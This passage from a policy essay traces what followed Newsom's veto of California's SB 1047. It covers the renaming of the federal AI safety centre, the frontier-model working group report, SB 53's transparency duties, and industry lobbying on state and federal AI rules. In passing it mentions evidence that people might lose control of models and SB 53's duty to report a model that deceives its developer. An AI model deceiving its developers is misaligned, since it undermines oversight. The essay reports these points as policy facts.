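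In its September letter, CalChamber argued that Congress's inaction on privacy and social media was a poor comparison, because AI safety was a global issue and the federal government was already working on it. It asked Newsom not to let the coming election push him into a hasty decision, because "election outcomes do not preclude California from acting next year". That was true, and a good reply to anyone who thought 2024 was California's last chance. But it made the offer to build on federal standards less reassuring, because if a new president abandoned the federal work, California would have lost a year and might have had little to build on.

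### What became of the federal route

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty that the coalition had cited in May. The AI Safety Institute had published a second draft of its misuse guidance days earlier. The AI Risk Management Framework survived because NIST had developed it under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave it a mandate from Congress.

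In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission changed along with its name. NIST (2026), in a presentation that March, listed five focus areas for the centre:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
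- protecting American AI from adversaries

Secure deployment can include preventing catastrophic misuse, but the list does not mention it.

CAISI continued to test frontier models and gained access to more of them. By June 2026 it had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements covered tests before and after deployment and research on the models' capabilities and security. This wider access supports the associations' view that a federal body could build expertise by working with companies. But the agreements depended on the companies' cooperation, and a change of political leadership was enough to reopen the earlier ones, which CAISI had renegotiated to follow directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

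The centre also tested Chinese models that anyone could download. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. The evaluations are useful, and a state bill could hardly have provided them, but they did not require American developers to do anything before releasing their own models.

Progress on the standards was slower. CAISI released a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, on how to design and run automated benchmarks for language models, and asked for comments, Executive Gov reported. NIST AI 800-4 collected practices and problems in dealing with AI systems after deployment. In July 2026 NIST also announced a platform for grading models in selected areas with data that only it would hold (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such scores should be more trustworthy, because developers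 can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

This was progress on measurement, but guidance on running benchmarks does not settle what score makes a model too dangerous to release. The associations were right that the science was immature. Its slow development also supports Wiener's warning about waiting for it to mature.

On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Opponents of SB 1047 had complained that developers could not tell what the state would expect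 of them. An unpublished framework does not solve that problem for developers outside the process, or let the public check what the companies have agreed to.

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre was supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre might still have been doing good work for the government, but a state that wanted to base a law on that work, as CalChamber had suggested in 2024, could no longer read its new findings.

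## What did the companies and associations support after the veto?

Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it selected models by size. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. CalChamber's coalition had made much the same argument since March. Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Chamber of Progress and Andrew Ng held a similar view, that the state should regulate uses of AI. Newsom added that any law had to adapt as the technology changed.

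Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". Chamber of Progress and others had come close to that view in their joint letter, which called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical". Newsom wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face clear and enforceable consequences. His message does not mention open-weight models, liability for modified copies or companies leaving California, so it is not evidence that those arguments persuaded him.

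Some of Governor Newsom's reasoning for the veto was weak. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but its safety duties concerned only critical harms.

The opponents welcomed the veto and said they were willing to work on alternatives. Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with his "responsible AI initiative" and the federal government, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta told The Verge it was "pleased" (*California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*). CalChamber asked for new policies that were technically feasible and conformed to national standards, and for the state to enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI. It also said it was ready to help ensure "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models".

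### The working group's report

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the evidence he thought SB 1047 had lacked. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made the group harder to dismiss as supporters of the bill.

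The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office about his next bill, the report endorsed no particular legislation but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". The report found that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown since its March draft, as had evidence that people might lose control of models. No catastrophe had happened, but this evidence of what models could do made it harder to call the harms entirely theoretical.

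The case for transparency was that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks. The report compared them to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It discussed outside evaluation of models, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law. It also partly supported the associations on the question of size. The group doubted that any single threshold would work, advised against thresholds based on company size, and wanted legislators to be able to change the measure itself as AI developed.

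### How SB 53 differed from SB 1047

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025, and then revised it to follow the report more closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the group's recommendations. Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

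The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators had removed the audits by September, and the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes made to answer opponents. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

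| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow it |
| Unreasonably risky models | Release prohibited | No prohibition |
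| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The loss of the release ban mattered most. Under SB 53, a large developer has to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous and what it does about the risk. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer breaks its published rules, but the developer writes those rules and can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to drop a safety promise quietly, which had been one of Wiener's worries about voluntary commitments, but it does not set a minimum level of safety.

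The fines are also much smaller for the biggest models. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to report the theft itself. SB 53 does require a report before anyone gets hurt in one case, when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

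SB 53 did little to fix the problem Newsom had given as his reason for the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied most of its duties to an even narrower group of companies. A state department has to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Who supported SB 53

In 2024, CalChamber said it could support a later bill built on voluntary commitments and federal standards, and SB 53 is a good test of that position. Wiener's office said the bill codified commitments that Google, Meta and others had already made, and created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Large developers had to explain how they incorporated national and international standards, but the state imposed no tests of its own. To address the complaint about duplicate rules, the bill let California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or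 guidance document as satisfying the state's requirements if it was at least as strict.

CalChamber still did not support the bill. In September 2025 it, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) were registered as opposed unless amended, a softer position than outright opposition. In a joint letter, which the committee reprinted, the three associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more.

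They complained that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had used the same example, so this was more than a lobbyist's talking point. But removing the revenue test would not have brought in DeepSeek's best-known models. By a standard estimate, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations:

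- 3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^26 = 3 percent of the bill's computing threshold

To cover such models, California would also have had to lower the computing threshold, and so regulate many more companies. The associations did not ask for a lower threshold in the part of the letter the committee printed.

They also wanted the bill to state that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. This was a reasonable request for clarity, but it mattered less than in 2024 because SB 53 contained no duty to prevent harm. They objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry, arguing that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. The working group had explained that existing law might not be enough, since a company can release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

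The associations said the bill imposed a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error. That was the maximum fine, and the amount depended on the severity of the violation. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on the 15-day reporting deadline, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The bill already let developers amend their reports later.

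CalChamber could fairly say that its conditions had not all been met, because in 2024 it had wanted to wait for NIST's standards, and NIST was still working on them. But SB 53 was about as close to "voluntary commitments in a bill" as a binding law could be, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* still listed CalChamber and TechNet among the bill's opponents when Newsom signed it. The 2024 offer was therefore weaker than it had sounded.

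Chamber of Progress and CCIA both asked Newsom to veto SB 53, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Chamber of Progress said the bill imposed "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, under which a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would have had few duties even if it trained a frontier model.

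Unlike the associations, Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, though Lima-Strong notes that it did not openly champion the bill either. After the signing, a spokesperson told KQED that the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and considered the law "a positive step in that direction". Meta gave up little by praising a bill that had already become law, but the praise was still a change from 2024, when the company had said that the required standards did not exist. The change is consistent with its complaints about SB 1047, because SB 53 left Meta free to decide whether to release a model's weights.

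Google's position on SB 53 is unclear. The committee listed it neither as a supporter nor as an opponent. This was normal for Google, which registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but publicly took a position on only one, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). The Markup reported that Google instead pays groups such as CalChamber to influence legislators on its behalf. Google's silence therefore may not mean it was neutral, but this doesn't show that Google directed CalChamber's work on SB 53. The bill would have required little new from Google in any case. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, told the committee that Google DeepMind already had a safety framework similar to Anthropic's.

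### Later laws in Europe, New York and California

Meta and Google had disagreed more openly in Europe that summer. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies could sign to help show they were complying with the EU's AI Act. Google signed, though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

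Like what the trade associations had wanted in 2024, the code was detailed guidance that experts wrote with industry's help and that companies could choose whether to use. But the code was tied to a binding law, so Meta still had to comply with the Act and would have to demonstrate this in some other way. Meta may have refused to sign for reasons other than safety, because the code also dealt with copyright, but it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

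New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 in a version stricter than SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Meta's and Google's positions on the act are unclear.

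California returned to outside audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to audit whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.

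These laws are milder than the audit requirement in SB 1047. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813 as voluntary. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, but SB 53, as Newsom signed it, did not require any frontier developer to hire one.

BSA, the business software association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, which could fragment regulation. It had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds two years earlier. The standards were still incomplete, but BSA had kept making this argument through several drafts of NIST's guidance. OpenAI supported both bills. It is unclear where Meta, Google, CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress stood on them.

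### Federal rules, or no state rules

After the veto, some people who called for a "federal approach" wanted Congress to pass a binding national standard that would replace state laws. Others wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, whether or not it passed a national standard. The associations had argued in 2024 that the federal government was already doing the work. That argument supports a national standard, but not a ban on state laws with no replacement.

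Congress considered such a ban in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety duties for frontier developers, and Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting requirement. In June the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. If the report was correct, Google and Meta were willing to block state laws before any federal law existed. The positions of CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress on the moratorium are harder to establish.

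In public, the companies emphasised the burden of following different rules in each state. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal legislation that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier AI. Meta also warned of a patchwork in its response to SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre. Either a national standard or a moratorium on state laws would address this concern, so the warning alone doesn't show which a company prefers. SB 53 itself partly addressed it by allowing California to accept compliance with a federal rule that was at least as strict, so a company that wanted one demanding set of rules could have had it once the federal government wrote them.

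By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Meta was also planning two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. IAPP reported that both would support candidates friendly to AI and that one would focus on California. Meta intended to put tens of millions of dollars into them, citing the growing number of inconsistent state laws. It was planning this spending to influence state legislatures while praising SB 53, the mildest law that California's legislature had produced, though candidates friendly to AI might still vote for a law like it.

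Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws late in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. The order called for officials to draft a national framework for Congress to pass, but created no safety duties for developers. It is unclear whether Meta or Google asked for the order.

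By 2026, support for binding federal rules had grown. When OpenAI backed California's two auditing bills in September, it also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Newsom called for national regulation the same day. OpenAI's position shows that a company can seek a federal standard without opposing state laws in the meantime.
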